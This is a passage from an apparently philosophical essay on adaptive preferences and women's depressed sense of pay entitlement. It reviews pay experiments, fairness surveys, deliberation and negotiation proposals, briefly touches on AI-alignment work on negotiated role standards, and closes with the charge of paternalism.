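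Jost (1997), in *An Experimental Replication of the Depressed-Entitlement Effect Among Women*, found a similar difference. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (1998), 132 students wrote an essay about buying computers and later said what they would pay an author for it. The women's figure was 18 per cent lower than the men's, although independent judges found the essays equally good.

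O'Brien and colleagues had 79 students circle every letter "e" in a dull text about environmental regulations, then let them take a bonus of up to $5. Men took $3.79 on average and women $2.73, although the women had completed more sections (7.8 on average, compared with 6.4) and were just as accurate. By these averages, the men took about 60 cents a section and the women about 35.

Other results are less clear. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 students for the lowest wage they would accept for a future job and found no significant difference between men and women overall. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2019) found no average difference between spouses' wage demands in an experiment with couples. *Now, Women Do Ask* (Kray, Kennedy and Lee, 2024) found that women from a leading American business school reported negotiating their salaries more often than men did, though someone can ask for more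 without thinking that less would be unfair.

These studies measured different things from the self-payment experiments, so none of them is a direct failed replication. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists no replication of Jost's study, successful or failed. The effect has appeared repeatedly for work already done, but much of this evidence comes from experiments with students and small sums of money.

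The difference also seems to depend on what people know about other people's pay. Women tend to compare their pay with other women's, and men with other men's. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which men and women who were led to expect the same pay felt entitled to similar amounts. They also cite *The Role of Status in Producing Depressed Entitlement* (Hogue and Yoder, 2003) as evidence that raising women's sense of their own status can remove the difference. One would expect this if unequal treatment had shaped the women's judgments.

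But the men's judgments may have adapted too. In the experiment with the environmental text, O'Brien and colleagues had some students unscramble sentences such as "Rich people deserve it" before saying what hourly pay they deserved. Men who did this named $11.47, compared with $8.61 for men who unscrambled neutral sentences. Women named $6.89 and $7.44 respectively, which was not a significant difference. The exercise had no significant effect on the bonuses either sex took. Still, the men's pay figures suggest that advantage, like deprivation, can distort a person's sense of fairness. Surveying both sexes would not cancel out the two distortions, because each favours men.

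### Judging other people's pay

Similar differences appear when people judge the pay of strangers. Adriaans, Sauer and Wrohlich (2024), in *The gender gap in fair earnings increases with age*, asked German employees to rate the earnings of fictitious workers whose sex, age, occupation and performance varied independently. The ratings implied that a fair monthly wage was 3,127 euros for a man and 3,029 euros for an otherwise identical woman, a gap of about 3 per cent. A gap appeared in both women's and men's ratings.

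The gap was significant for workers aged 45 or 60, but not for those aged 30. Adriaans and colleagues suggest that respondents may have assumed that older women had taken career breaks. If so, part of the gap reflects a guess about experience rather than a belief that women deserve less for the same work.

Sauer's *Gender Bias in Justice Evaluations of Earnings* (2020) found that full-time employees favoured men more strongly in German states with larger actual pay gaps. This is good evidence that people's sense of fairness follows what they see around them, but it isn't conclusive. The result for women alone narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058), and the states with small gaps were mainly in the former East Germany, which also has a different history.

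People who are worse off do not always accept their position. Sauer found no overall bias among social science students. In a survey of 15,759 German students, *Fairness Evaluations of Higher Education Graduates' Earnings* reports that 33 per cent of women thought an earnings gap between graduates was unjustified, compared with 17 per cent of men.

A partly adapted judgment can also still improve matters. Sauer puts the German pay gap at about 8 per cent after adjustment for occupation and factors such as education. If employers had instead paid what Adriaans and colleagues' respondents thought fair, the gap would have been about 3 per cent. Suppose people always regard a fixed share *k* of the existing gap as fair, and employers keep adopting their view. After *n* rounds,

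gap = *k*ⁿ × original gap

If *k* is three eighths, a gap of 8 per cent falls to 3 per cent after one round, then to about 1.1 and about 0.4 in the next two. If *k* is 1, asking people never changes anything. No study has followed people through such rounds, and *k* might rise as the remaining gap becomes harder to notice. But the regress does not make it pointless to ask people what is fair.

### Entitlement, deliberation and negotiation

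Begon distinguishes people's interests from their entitlements, which offers a way to resist an adapted preference without insulting the person who has it. This works well for wants, because a woman who does not want a job is not claiming anything about whether women are entitled to it.

Standards set by the people affected work less well for judgments of fairness. A woman who thinks lower pay is fair is making a claim about justice, and anyone who sets that claim aside has to believe she is mistaken. They don't have to think she is irrational, because if she judged her pay by what other women earn, she reasoned sensibly from unrepresentative evidence.

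Begon can end the regress only with an independent account of what people are entitled to. The capability approach supplies one, but someone who rejects it will ask who wrote it and why their judgment should be trusted, so for that person the regress continues.

Khader, whose definition rests on basic flourishing, wants outsiders to deliberate with the people concerned before deciding that a preference is adaptive. This can correct mistakes on both sides. The women in the 50/20 record might explain that they dislike the job's hours, which an employer could change, and not the work itself.

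Participants may bring adapted judgments to the deliberation, and someone has to decide who takes part and when it ends. Suppose everyone concludes that women deserve less pay. Khader could accept this conclusion or reject it by appealing to flourishing, and her definition of adaptive preference favours rejecting it. She wants deliberation across cultures to help define flourishing, which makes one society's prejudices less likely to determine the answer. But participants from different cultures could still share a prejudice, so deliberation improves the standard without guaranteeing that it is free of adaptation.

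*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on. A hiring model might then have to follow the rules of a fair recruiter, even if employers prefer something else. There is good reason to include disadvantaged groups. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States proposed rules that differed from developers' own. Li also warns that participation could make inequality worse, because some communities are better equipped to take part than others.

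Low expectations can affect a negotiation in the same way. Suppose men and women negotiate over 70 jobs and split the difference between their claims. The men offer the women 20 jobs. If the women ask for 35, they get 27 or 28, but if they have come to think 25 is fair, they get 22 or 23. Everyone agrees to the deal in both cases, so agreement alone does not reveal the problem. A guaranteed minimum would protect the women, but someone would have to set it. If the parties negotiate the minimum too, the regress continues, and if someone sets it for them, it needs a justification other than their agreement.

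### The charge of paternalism

Stopping the regress with a standard that isn't based on preferences allows someone to overrule deprived people about their own treatment. A reformer can cite women's testimony when they call a standard unfair, and dismiss their judgment as adapted when they call it fair. Nothing the women say could then count against the reformer, so consulting them is a formality.

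Critics also tend to suspect adaptation in people who already have little power. They often describe poor women's judgments as adapted, but seldom say this of executives or of the reformers themselves, although O'Brien and colleagues' experiment changed men's sense of what they deserved more than women's. A reformer who tells women that she knows which standard suits them may wrong them much as an employer once did by telling them that he knew which jobs suited them, even if she is right about the standard. She may also be mistaken about the standard, since she has less at stake than they do and knows less about their lives.

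This is a strong objection to deciding on people's behalf without consulting them, or to treating their disagreement as a symptom of adaptation. A reformer can partly answer it by saying in advance what evidence would change her mind. The experiments on pay suggest one way to do this. She tells women what men earn for the same work, makes sure they could really get the higher wage, and asks them again whether the lower wage is fair. If they still think it is and can explain why, she should take this as evidence against her own view. They may still have adapted, but she can no longer blame their judgment on ignorance of what others earn.

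Deferring to a group can also mean overruling some of its members. If the 30 women who lost interest in the job think that women belong in other work, and the developer adopts the majority view, the 20 who still want the job may lose the chance to get it. The developer can respect the 30 women's choices about their own work without letting them choose for everyone else.

The charge of paternalism is therefore much stronger against pushing the 30 women into the job than against keeping it open to them. Equal pay for equal work is also less open to the charge than pushing them into the job. Paying women as much as men overrules any woman who thought lower pay was fair, but she can still live as she did before.
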